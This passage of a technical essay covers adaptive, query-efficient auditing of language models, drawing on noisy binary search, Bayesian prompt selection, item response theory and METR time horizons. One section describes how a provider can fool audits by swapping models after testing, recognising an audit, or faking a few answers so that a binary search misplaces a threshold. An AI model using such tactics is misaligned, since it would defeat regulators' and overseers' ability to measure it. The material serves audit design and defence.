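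A psychometric function doesn't have one error rate, though. The made-up model from the earlier sections gives way in 80% of six-round conversations and 47.5% of four-round ones, so answers become less informative exactly where the threshold is. Karp and Kleinberg (2007), in *Noisy binary search and its applications*, posed a version of the problem that allows for this. They imagined a row of coins, each more likely to land heads than the one before. For an auditor, each coin is a level and heads means that the model gives way. The problem has these parts:

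- $n$ is the number of levels, and $p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_n$ are the unknown probabilities of giving way at each.
- $\tau$ is the target probability, such as 0.5.
- $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance around the target.
- $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of a wrong result.

The auditor must name two neighboring levels, $i$ and $i+1$, such that the range from $p_i$ to $p_{i+1}$ overlaps the interval from $\tau - \varepsilon$ to $\tau + \varepsilon$. This covers both a gradual curve, where some level has a probability close to the target, and a sudden one that jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 between two levels. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ applies to the probability, like the regret that Audiffren and Bresciani measured, not to the number of rounds or tokens, so on a flat curve, levels far apart can all be correct.

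Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, found almost exactly how many queries this takes. Their algorithm needs at most

$$\frac{1}{C_{\tau,\varepsilon}}\left(\log_2 n + O\!\left(\log^{2/3} n\,\log^{1/3}\tfrac{1}{\delta} + \log\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right)\right)$$

queries to succeed with probability $1-\delta$. The terms inside $O(\cdot)$ grow more slowly than $\log_2 n$ when $\delta$ is fixed. $C_{\tau,\varepsilon}$ is the largest number of bits that one answer can carry about the threshold's position if every level has a probability of either $\tau - \varepsilon$ or $\tau + \varepsilon$. Such a curve is the hardest to search, since every level is as close to the target as it can be without counting as a correct result. Gretta and Price also proved that on these curves no method can succeed with probability $1-\delta$ and average fewer than about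 $(1-\delta)\log_2 n / C_{\tau,\varepsilon}$ queries.

Take a target of 50%, for which $C_{\tau,\varepsilon} = 1 - h(\tfrac12 + \varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is 0.029 bits per query, and $\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$, so the main term is $9.97/0.029 \approx 343$ queries. Other tolerances and numbers of levels give:

| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Bits per query | Queries, 1,000 levels | Queries, 10,000 levels |
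|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0290 | 343 | 457 |
| 0.05 | 0.0072 | 1,379 | 1,839 |
| 0.01 | 0.00029 | 34,500 | 46,000 |

An auditor needs only a third more queries to search a scale of prompt lengths that is ten times as fine, but a hundred times as many to estimate a failure probability to within a tolerance ten times as small.

The table leaves out the slower-growing terms, which aren't small in practice. In Gretta and Price's experiments, their algorithm used 28% of its queries on a stage that is negligible in theory. They compared it with an ordinary binary search that repeats each query enough times to trust the majority answer. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their algorithm needed fewer queries only from about 1,000 levels upward, and at a billion levels it used 2.3 times fewer. Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms were much worse. Gretta and Price estimated that the better one would need fewer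 queries than the repeated binary search only when $n$ is above $10^{10^{11}}$. These results give no reason to prefer the more complex algorithms for a pushback audit with a dozen levels.

### What precision costs

The squared tolerance comes from the shape of the entropy curve. Suppose the auditor queries a level that is equally likely to be above or below the threshold, so that its probability is $\tau + \varepsilon$ or $\tau - \varepsilon$. By the formula from the previous section, the expected information gain is

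$$h(\tau) - \tfrac12\big[h(\tau+\varepsilon) + h(\tau-\varepsilon)\big] \approx -\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\,h''(\tau) = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\,\tau(1-\tau)\ln 2}.$$

Moving up by $\varepsilon$ changes the entropy by about $\varepsilon h'(\tau)$ and moving down changes it by about $-\varepsilon h'(\tau)$, so these changes cancel and leave only the $\varepsilon^2$ term. Halving the tolerance therefore quarters the information in each answer and quadruples the number of queries needed, just as halving a standard error quadruples the sample size needed. An adaptive method can choose where to query, but it can't make answers near the threshold less random.

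The factor $\tau(1-\tau)$ somewhat reduces the number of queries needed for extreme targets. With 1,000 levels and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a 15% target needs about 700 queries, compared with 1,379 for a 50% target. This reduction is less useful than it looks, because an error of five percentage points either way is a third of the 15% target failure rate.

These numbers are for the hardest curves, so most audits need fewer queries. If a model's behavior changed so sharply that its answers were 90% reliable on both sides of the threshold, the main term for 1,000 levels would be 19 queries. Gretta and Price's algorithm doesn't take advantage of such an easy curve, and they leave finding an algorithm that does as an open problem.

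A gradual curve allows a smaller saving than the contrast between 500 and 10 suggests. In the made-up model, with the other three parameters known, one query at four rounds provides 0.181 units of information about the threshold parameter $a$, while the average over one to eight rounds is 0.074. The fixed design of 160 queries, 20 at each length, therefore provides as much information as 65 queries at four rounds. Using those 65 instead would save about 60%, requiring 325 replies from the model rather than 880. A real adaptive method would save less, because it must first find out that four rounds is the right length. If the auditor had known less and spread the 160 queries evenly from one to 80 rounds, they would have provided only as much information as about seven queries at four rounds. Adaptive choice saves most when the auditor starts with little idea of where the threshold is. At four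 rounds, estimating $a$ with a standard error of half a round takes 22 queries, and a quarter of a round takes 88.

### Saving queries among unrelated prompts

Random answers also allow a way of saving queries that wasn't available in the search for one failing case. When each prompt needs several runs, an auditor can stop rerunning a prompt once the model's behavior on it is clear, even if the results for one prompt reveal nothing about another.

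Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, developed a method for this. Each of $M$ prompts has an unknown pass rate $\theta_m$, the probability that the model shows some behavior, such as refusing a harmful request. The auditor describes what is known about $\theta_m$ with a Beta distribution, a family of curves over the probabilities from 0 to 1. If the prior is $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$ and the prompt passes $r$ of $n$ runs, the posterior is

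$$\text{Beta}(\alpha + r,\ \beta + n - r).$$

The auditor wants to know how many prompts have a pass rate above a threshold $\nu$. If $\gamma_m$ is the posterior probability that prompt $m$'s pass rate $\theta_m$ is at most $\nu$, the variance of that number is $\sum_m \gamma_m(1-\gamma_m)$. Before each run, the method calculates how much this variance would fall if each prompt passed or failed, weights the two reductions by their probabilities, and picks the prompt with the largest expected reduction. The greedy version takes those probabilities from the posterior mean. The Thompson sampling version draws a pass rate from each posterior instead, so it explores more.

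Suppose $\nu = 0.9$ and two prompts each start from a uniform prior, $\text{Beta}(1,1)$. The first passes all three of its runs. Its posterior is $\text{Beta}(4,1)$, so $\gamma = 0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, and it contributes 0.226 to the variance. One more run is expected to lower that by 0.017. The second prompt fails all three of its runs, which leaves a one in 10,000 chance that its pass rate is above 0.9. Another run on it would give the auditor almost no information, so the method runs the first prompt next.

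Kher and colleagues tried this on four benchmarks and compared it with cycling through the prompts in order:

| Benchmark | System | Prompts | A run passes if | Runs saved by the greedy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-4o mini against GPT-4.1 nano | 80 | a judge model prefers GPT-4o mini's reply | over 50% |
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.4 mini as an agent | 15 | the agent completes a simulated household task | 43–44% on the two agent benchmarks |
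| GAIA | GPT-5.4 nano with web search | 27 | the answer to a research question is correct | 43–44% on the two agent benchmarks |
| JailbreakBench | GPT-4o mini | 100 | the model refuses a harmful request | no significant saving |

On JailbreakBench, the model refused most of the prompts more than 95% of the time, and the cutoff $\nu$ was 0.95. Starting from a uniform prior, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a refusal rate is above 0.95. Nearly every prompt therefore needed a long series of runs, so the adaptive method spread its queries much as the fixed cycle did. With $\nu = 0.8$, only 13 refusals in a row are enough. The method can then stop querying the easy prompts early and concentrate on the doubtful ones, and for values of $\nu$ up to 0.8 it saved 54 to 84% of queries on the same benchmark. The saving disappears only when the prompts behave alike and also lie so close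 to the cutoff that none of them is easy to settle.

Kher and colleagues also varied $\nu$ from 0.5 to 0.95, and the greedy version had a lower average error than the fixed cycle in 22 of 25 combinations of benchmark and cutoff. In a simulated comparison of two systems, with half as many runs per system as there were prompts, a joint version identified the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the fixed cycle. These savings are useful when each run is a long agent task, but in most settings they are only a factor of about two, because the answer to one prompt doesn't settle any other. An auditor who gives 100 questions the pushback test could save queries both by using the order of the rounds within each question and by moving on from a question once its threshold is clear.

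### When the provider can change the model

All the calculations so far assume that the auditor wants to know about the model answering the queries. A regulator usually wants to know about the model the public will use, and a company could show the regulator one model and deploy another.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, studied this problem for one measure of fairness, demographic parity. If a bank's model approves 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in another, its parity gap is 0.15. The bank may replace the model after the audit, but the new model must give the same answers on the applicants the regulator tested, because the regulator could test them again. The regulator knows which class of models the bank uses (say, linear models) but not the exact model.

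Let $V$ be all the models in that class that agree with the recorded answers. The *diameter* of $V$ is the largest difference in parity gap between any two of them, so it measures how far the bank could move the gap without getting caught. An audit is *manipulation-proof* to within $\varepsilon$ if the diameter is below $\varepsilon$. The smallest number of queries that guarantees this, for a method that makes no random choices, follows from a recursion:

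$$\text{Cost}(V) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the diameter of } V \text{ is below } \varepsilon \\ 1 + \min_x \max_y \text{Cost}(V[x,y]) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$V[x,y]$ contains the models in $V$ that give answer $y$ to applicant $x$. The regulator picks the applicant for whom the less helpful answer leaves the fewest queries still to make. If the regulator knows that the bank approves everyone above some credit score and will keep to a rule of this kind, binary search finds the cutoff among 1,000 scores in about 10 queries. After that, the bank can't change any decision. For most model classes the recursion is much harder to use, and Yan and Zhang proved that its value is hard even to approximate.

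Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, looked at the opposite extreme, a class that contains every possible way of approving and rejecting the applicants. Let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the shares of the two groups that the regulator tests. The diameter is then always

$$2 - (s_1 + s_0).$$

No recorded answer restricts the bank's decision about anyone else. The bank could still approve all the untested applicants in one group and reject all those in the other, or do the reverse. The diameter depends only on how many applicants the regulator tests in each group, so drawing them at random in the right proportions does as well as any adaptive strategy. Suppose there are 500 applicants in each group and the regulator tests 50 from each. The diameter is then 1.8 out of a possible 2, and getting it below 0.1 means testing more than 95% of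 all applicants. The same obstacle arises in the search for one failing case among unrelated ones.

No real model class is quite this flexible. Godinot and colleagues extend the argument to models that can fit any answers on the tested applicants and remain accurate on the rest, and conclude that large models in current use can't be audited more efficiently than by random sampling. This step is weaker than the theorem because it gives the same lower bound on the diameter for every strategy but doesn't show that random sampling reaches it. Their experiments do support the general trend. When they audited a random 10% of three datasets, model classes that could fit arbitrary labels more easily left more room for manipulation. On two of the datasets, the diameter came close to 2 for the most flexible models. On the largest dataset, linear models left very little room.

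Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness a company can always add after an audit of $B$ queries. Let $N$ be the number of people whose decisions the company would like to reverse in order to widen the gap, and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. If the company can use any model at all, it can widen the gap by at least

$$\frac{N - B}{s_{\max}}.$$

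With two groups of 500, half of each approved, $N$ is 500. After 100 queries, a company whose model had no gap could still deploy one with a gap of 0.8. A real audit may do worse, because the auditor in this analysis picks the audit set knowing which decisions the company would reverse, and a real auditor would have to use queries to learn that. When the researchers restricted the company to logistic regression or a small neural network, the changes it could make were much smaller than the bound. Audit sets chosen near the model's decision boundary also did better than random ones. Careful selection helps here because the model class is limited, as with the bank's credit-score rule.

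### Does the impossibility result apply to thresholds?

Language models are about as flexible as models get, but for two reasons this doesn't make adaptive threshold searches on them pointless.

The theorem is about a model that may change after the audit. An auditor who wants to know how many rounds of pushback the current model withstands doesn't need the diameter to be small. A precise estimate is enough, and the savings calculated above still apply.

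The other reason is that a threshold search assumes an order. With 20 levels and no randomness, there are 1,048,576 possible patterns of success and failure, and only 21 of them switch from success to failure at most once. If the auditor can be sure that the deployed model follows one of those 21, about five queries identify which one, and a provider can't swap in a model with a different threshold. Otherwise, the provider could deploy a model that agrees on the five tested levels and does anything at the other 15. A model's flexibility therefore matters less than whether something guarantees that its failures follow the order of the scale. The observer's eye provides that guarantee, at least approximately, in a study of human vision, but nothing provides it for a model that a provider is free to replace.

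*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) offers a way to describe the cases between these extremes. It builds on the star number from learning theory, which is the largest number of inputs for which the model class allows each answer to change while the others stay the same. For $n$ unrelated cases with at most one failure, the star number is $n$. For ordered levels it is 2, because only the two levels next to the threshold can change without affecting others. Ajarra and Basu define a version for comparisons between members of different groups, and prove that the number of queries a fairness audit needs grows with it, up to a limit set by the required precision. This addresses a question that Yan and Zhang had left open. Their method also works when the model's owner falsifies some answers, provided the falsification rate stays below one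 half. At one half, an answer carries no information, just as $I(p)$ falls to zero in noisy binary search.

Sampled replies make a replaced model harder to detect. The fairness results rely on the auditor being able to repeat a query and notice a different answer. But a language model may answer the same query differently even when it hasn't been replaced, so the auditor has to compare proportions instead of single replies. To be reasonably sure of detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 80%, the auditor needs a few hundred replies from each model at that level.

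A provider that recognizes an audit can also falsify its answers while the audit is running, without replacing the model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that this requires few changed answers. In an audit of 400 people, 200 from each group, one changed answer moves a group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so two changed answers can hide a disparity of one percentage point.

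An adaptive search can be even more vulnerable to false answers. Suppose prompts can be up to length 1,000, a model's breaking point is at length 100, and the provider fakes a success on the first query, at length 500. Binary search then tries only longer prompts, the model fails on all of them, and the auditor reports a breaking point of about 500, five times the true value, because of one false answer. A Bayesian method that allows for errors would return to lengths near 500 after so many failures, and the provider would have to keep faking successes there.

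As a remedy, Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the provider which queries the auditor uses. The provider first answers a large set of candidate queries and commits to the answers. The auditor then retrieves some of them through a cryptographic protocol that doesn't reveal which ones. To pass reliably, the provider has to falsify answers across the whole set, which makes it more likely to be caught on one of the few queries whose true answers the auditor already knows. In experiments on three datasets, where the provider tried to hide half of its parity gap, this method was often about twice as likely as an ordinary audit to detect the manipulation.

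The doubling probably occurs because the formula for the number of falsified answers includes a safety margin, which is larger than the permitted gap for the gaps and sample sizes in these experiments. The provider can do no more than erase its gap completely, which requires falsifying twice as large a share of answers as hiding half of it. A provider willing to risk failing the audit could falsify fewer.

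In principle, an auditor could run a binary search inside such a committed set, and the provider wouldn't see the search approaching the threshold. But the provider would have to run the model on every candidate beforehand, so the adaptive search would no longer save any computation.

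## What takes the place of stimulus intensity for a language model

An experimenter studying human vision can double the brightness of a light and check the change with a meter. Most prompts have no comparable property to adjust. One question about contract law may be harder than another, but no instrument measures how much harder. Without ordered levels, an auditor has to search unrelated cases, where adaptive methods save few queries. Auditors have found an order in three ways, each based on a different assumption.

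| Scale | Example | Where the numbers come from | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | contrast of an image | measuring the input | behavior depends on this property and little else |
| Natural quantity | rounds of pushback, hours of skilled work | counting or timing | more of the quantity means more difficulty |
| Calibrated difficulty | a quiz question rated 1.2 | earlier answers by models or people | all models find the same items hard, by the same amounts |

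### Physical scales

In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) gave a kind of eye test to eight small open models that accept images as well as text. Each image contained random noise, filtered to make its pattern coarse or fine. The contrast ran from 0, a uniform gray, to 0.8 in 160 equally spaced levels. The researchers asked "Is there a pattern on the image?" in 25 different wordings and used ten images for each combination of contrast, coarseness and wording. This is the method of constant stimuli, and it took 40,000 yes-or-no answers per model for each degree of coarseness.

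For each wording and coarseness they fitted a Weibull curve,

$$P(c) = 1 - e^{-(c/c_0)^s},$$

where $c$ is the contrast, $c_0$ sets the position of the curve and $s$ its steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which $P(c)$ is 50%, and the sensitivity is one divided by the threshold.

People are most sensitive to patterns of medium coarseness. Some models showed a similar peak, but none matched the human curve in both shape and overall level. Correlation with the human curve ranged from 0.31 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to 0.86 for the 3-billion-parameter version. LLaVA-1.5 came closest to the human level of sensitivity, but its curve had a correlation of only 0.54. The thresholds also predicted results outside the eye test, since two InternVL3 models lost the most accuracy at recognizing photographs when the researchers disturbed the degree of coarseness to which each model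 was most sensitive.

A physical scale doesn't remove the effect of wording, though. The InternVL2.5 models often changed their answers to the same image when the question's wording changed, while LLaVA-1.5 was more consistent. A model can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always answering yes. Some of the rewordings also change the question's meaning. If "pattern" is replaced with "noise" or "composition", a model could easily answer yes for an image in which a person would see no pattern.

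The fitted curve makes this problem worse because it has no guess rate. Suppose a model says yes to 30% of blank images and $s = 2$. Its answers reach 50% yes at a contrast about 30% lower than the one at which it detects half the patterns, so a tendency to say yes looks like greater sensitivity to contrast. The experiment included zero-contrast images, so the researchers could have estimated a guess rate for each wording.

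Each curve took 1,600 queries, while about 30 trials were enough to estimate a threshold in Tanner's simulations. The adaptive methods from psychophysics carry over most directly to behaviors that have a physical scale, but few of the behaviors that auditors worry about have one.

### Natural quantities

Counts and times are the next best choice. Examples include the number of rounds of pushback, the length of a prompt, and the number of instructions in it. Two auditors will agree on the level without measuring anything. Sometimes an auditor can also predict the threshold with a simple calculation. If a model follows each formatting instruction 90% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all $k$ of them with probability $0.9^k$, which first drops below 50% at seven instructions. Real instructions interfere with one another, so the auditor would still have to test the prediction.

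METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a task takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

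Here $t$ is the human time, $b$ is the slope and $h$ is the *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon is a 50% threshold, like the one for pushback, on a scale where each doubling of task length is one step.

AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, uses Claude Opus 4.5 as an example, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. If the slope were 0.4, a value chosen here for illustration, the model would complete 40% of tasks twice that long and 80% of tasks that take about 26 minutes. A company that needs reliable work would care more about the 80% horizon than the 50% horizon.

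*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' horizons on new, harder tasks with checkable answers had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Locating a 27-hour threshold requires both shorter and longer tasks, so somebody has to time people on work that lasts most of a week, or estimate how long it would take them.

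This makes the scale uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR's original analysis treated the average time of successful human attempts as a task's exact length. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

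The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every variation. This makes sense, because multiplying every task length by the same factor shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, the long tasks are longer for a typical expert than they appear, and horizons have grown faster than the published trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

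A bigger problem is that time may not measure difficulty. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore fail at a short task of one kind and succeed at a much longer task of another, so a time horizon is only meaningful for the kind of task used to measure it.

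Even within one kind, tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and this flattens the fitted curve. A shallow slope could mean that the model succeeds at random on each task, or that it always solves some five-hour tasks and never solves others. Running each task several times would show which. (The formula also has success falling steadily with task length, which leaves no room for dips and recoveries.)

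### Difficulty calculated from answers

When no count or clock puts the items in order, an auditor can order them by how others did on them. Educational testers have done this for decades with *item response theory*. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma(\theta - \beta)$$

The test taker has an ability $\theta$ and the item has a difficulty $\beta$, both measured in logits. A model passes an item 73% of the time when its ability is one logit above the item's difficulty, 50% when $\theta = \beta$, and 27% when its ability is one logit below. A model's ability is therefore its 50% threshold on the difficulty scale. The probability of failure, $\sigma(\beta - \theta)$, is the logistic psychometric function with a slope of one and no guesses or lapses.

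The model makes a strong claim about items. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - \beta,$$

and if one subtracts this expression for a hard item from the same expression for an easy one, $\theta$ cancels. The gap between two items is therefore the same for everyone. Suppose one model passes item A 73% of the time and item B 50% of the time. Any other model that passes A 50% of the time must then pass B 27% of the time. If this is true, an auditor can measure difficulties on one group of models and use them on another. If models disagree about which items are hard, there isn't a single scale to search.

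The formula also shows which items to use. In the Rasch model, $P$ changes with $\theta$ at the rate $P(1-P)$, so the information that one answer gives about $\theta$, calculated as for the pushback threshold, is

$$I(\theta) = P(1-P).$$

The information from a test item is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing. It is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. At 95% it is 0.0475, so an auditor needs about five such items to learn as much as from one at 50%. At 99%, the auditor needs about 25. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a difference between models that easy items hide. A Claude Opus model and a Qwen Plus model scored 91.3% and 90.4% on the science test GPQA, but differed by more than 20 points on the harder SuperGPQA.

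Many researchers use versions of this statistical model with more parameters. The two-parameter version gives each item a *discrimination* $a$, so that $P = \sigma(a(\theta - \beta))$ and the information is $a^2P(1-P)$. An item with twice the discrimination gives four times as much information at the same pass rate. The three-parameter version adds a guess rate, which raises the pass rate of the most informative items above 50%. With a guess rate of 25%, as on a multiple-choice question with four options, the most informative items are those the language model gets right about 68% of the time, and these give only 62% as much information as an item with a 50% pass rate and no guessing.

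### Choosing items adaptively

A test with calibrated items can follow the same loop as ZEST. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused item that gives the most information at that estimate. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used this loop in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* to track language models during training. They calculated item difficulties and discriminations from public results of 102 models on six benchmarks, then tested 61 to 94 saved versions of each of six other models. The selected items went from easy to hard as training progressed.

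They also separated the benefit of choosing items from the benefit of scoring them by difficulty. The rank error below is the difference between a model's ranks on two benchmarks that test the same skill. The fluctuation is how much the score jumped between successive saved versions of the model, relative to the score's overall change.

| | Random items, scored by accuracy | Random items, scored by ability | Adaptive items, scored by ability |
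|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error, 10 items | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank error, 500 items | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation, 10 items | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation, 500 items | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Ten adaptively chosen items ranked models nearly as well as 500 random ones. With a budget of 500 items, adaptive choice hardly improved the rankings but made the scores steadier. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the adaptive method ranked models better than random sampling with fifty times as many items, and its scores fluctuated less. This is partly because the method avoids mislabeled questions, which tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01.

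*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, which uses the three-parameter version and estimates item difficulties from the responses of more than 3,000 models. ATLAS picks at random among the five most informative items and stops once the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough, after at least 30 items. The paper's headline figure is up to 90% fewer items. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, ATLAS needed 41 of 5,600 items, and its ability estimates differed from those based on all the items by 0.157 on average.

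If abilities follow a standard normal distribution, a model in the middle that moves up by 0.157 overtakes about 6% of the others, or nearly 190 out of 3,000. This precision is enough to tell weak models from strong ones but not to rank close competitors.

Comparing an adaptive test with a full item bank can also overstate the benefit of choosing questions adaptively. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 38 models on 2,815 exam questions whose difficulties were estimated from the answers of more than 40,000 Chinese medical students. Their adaptive test used 1.3% of the questions, about 37, and its results correlated at 0.988 with those from the whole bank. But the bank's questions were nearly equal in difficulty, with a standard deviation of only 0.20. By the information formula, about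 44 random questions would measure a model of average ability with the same standard error of 0.3. For such a model, most of the reduction in questions came from stopping early. Choosing questions would matter more for a model far more able than the students, but the bank has few questions hard enough for it.

Fluid Benchmarking has a similar ceiling. All items that none of the 102 models answered correctly get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model quickly reaches these items, and the scale doesn't rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues recommend recalibrating regularly. That is easy for popular benchmarks with public results, including the safety tests to which *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same selection rule. But a behavior that nobody has tested on a hundred models has no such results to calibrate from.

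### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

Wang and colleagues designed Dynamic Boundary Evaluation for that situation. It builds a difficulty scale from nine reference models and adds new items when a model falls off the end. The nine are open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek families. There are four categories, each with its own scale. One covers refusals of harmful requests, and the other three work as follows:

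- In *instruction following*, an item is a writing task with formatting constraints, such as a word limit or a required number of paragraphs. A program checks whether the reply satisfies them.
- In *over-refusal*, an item is a harmless request that resembles a dangerous one, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The model passes if it helps.
- In *sycophancy resistance*, an item is a factual question in which the user argues for a wrong answer. The model passes if it sticks to the right one.

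Each item combines a basic request with up to three additions that make it harder. For instruction following, 823 tasks and 83 types of constraint allow about 76 million combinations of one task with three constraints. For sycophancy, there are 47 persuasion tactics, such as appeals to authority. Each combination of question and tactics gets a difficulty in logits, whereas the auditor in the pushback audit could count the rounds but had no number for how forcefully the user objects.

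To build a scale, the researchers drew 500 random combinations per category and ran each one 40 times on all nine reference models, for up to 180,000 runs per category. They kept a combination as an item if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. This left 183 items for instruction following, 299 for over-refusal and 416 for sycophancy. They then fitted the Rasch model to the pass counts to estimate each model's ability and each item's difficulty. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted pass rates, so they fixed the average ability of the nine models at zero.

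A new model first takes an adaptive test on these items. If its ability seems to lie outside the range of the nine, a search looks for items that it passes about half the time. In the instruction-following category, the search picks a task and a set of constraints, runs the model on the combination several times, and gives it the reward

$$r = 1 - 2\,|\hat{p} - 0.5|,$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed pass rate. The reward is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.4 at 20% or 80%, and 0 if the model always passes or always fails. Tasks and constraints that have earned high rewards become more likely choices later, through the Thompson sampling that Kher and colleagues used to pick prompts. If the combination was too easy, the search tends to add constraints, and if it was too hard, it tends to use fewer. That part works much like a staircase, except that nobody knows beforehand how much harder one more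 constraint will make the task.

The search usually stops at about 50 items. The nine reference models then answer each of these 40 times to place the new items on the old scale, which takes 18,000 runs. The method therefore reduces queries to the audited model but requires many more to open models. This suits an auditor with plenty of computing power but limited access to the audited model.

Wang and colleagues ran the search on each of the nine reference models to check whether stronger models received harder items, as they should. The rank correlation between a model's ability and the average difficulty of its items ranged from 0.90 to 0.97 across the four categories. A model's own answers helped to set those difficulties, which could inflate the correlation, but it still ranged from 0.82 to 0.97 when those answers were left out.

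The Rasch model fits individual items less well. In the three categories above, its predicted pass rates typically missed the observed ones by 14 to 29 percentage points, depending on the language model. Chance variation in 40 runs accounts for only about 8 points. The scale is therefore better for estimating a model's ability than for predicting how it will do on a particular prompt. An auditor can estimate ability more precisely by spreading queries across items. With a typical miss of 20 points, running 40 items once each gives a standard error of about 0.34 logits, compared with about 0.8 for running one item 40 times.

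Wang and colleagues then tested five models from families that weren't among the nine. They compared each model's adaptive estimate with the estimate from all the items in the category:

| | Over-refusal | Instruction following | Sycophancy resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the nine models | −1.27 to 0.81 | −1.25 to 0.96 | −2.44 to 2.18 |
| Average gap, models inside the range | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
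| Average gap, models outside the range | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.71 |

A gap of 0.24 corresponds to about six percentage points on an item near 50%. Errors were larger for models outside the range, except in instruction following, where the only model outside the range was close to its edge. But each of these averages comes from one or two models. The sycophancy figure of 0.71 averages a gap of 0.07 for Falcon-H1R-7B and one of 1.35 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

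The second case is troubling because the adaptive test estimated Phi-4-reasoning-plus at 1.78, while the full set of items gave 3.13. On an item where the first estimate predicts that the model resists the user half the time, the second predicts 79%. The adaptive estimate was also within the range of the nine models, so an auditor who looked only at that number would have seen no reason to extend the scale. Adding new items raised the adaptive estimate to 2.35, still below the 2.96 estimated from all the items, old and new.

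Even the full estimates can move more than their standard errors suggest. For Falcon-H1R-7B on instruction following, new items raised the ability estimate from 1.38 to 1.76, an increase of more than ten times the standard error of 0.03. That standard error is calculated on the assumption that the item difficulties are exactly right and that one number describes the model's ability.

### Can one scale serve every model, language and wording?

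The Rasch model requires the difficulty gap between two items to be the same for every test taker, and several studies have checked versions of this. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation dropped one of its nine reference models and recalculated the item difficulties. The order of the items was almost unchanged, with rank correlations of at least 0.978, but the difficulties moved 2.5 to 3.6 times as much as they should have if the Rasch model were exactly true. This suggests that the same items are mostly hard for all nine models, but that how hard they are varies somewhat from model to model.

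Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, looked for separate abilities within a single benchmark. Using 1,000 open models, they estimated one ability for science and mathematics questions and another for all the rest. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, but a statistical model with both predicted held-out answers better than one with a single ability. The difference hardly matters for most language models, since the two standardized abilities were nearly equal in 83.5% of them. The exceptions were largely models tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, whose science ability was 0.88 standard deviations higher than its other ability. An adaptive test that gave such a model mostly history questions would underestimate its ability in physics.

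Paquin and Jain also tried to predict difficulty from the text of the questions, but a language encoder given each question and its answer options explained only about 13% of the variation. An auditor therefore can't measure a new prompt's difficulty directly, as one can with contrast or length, and has to run the prompt on other models first.

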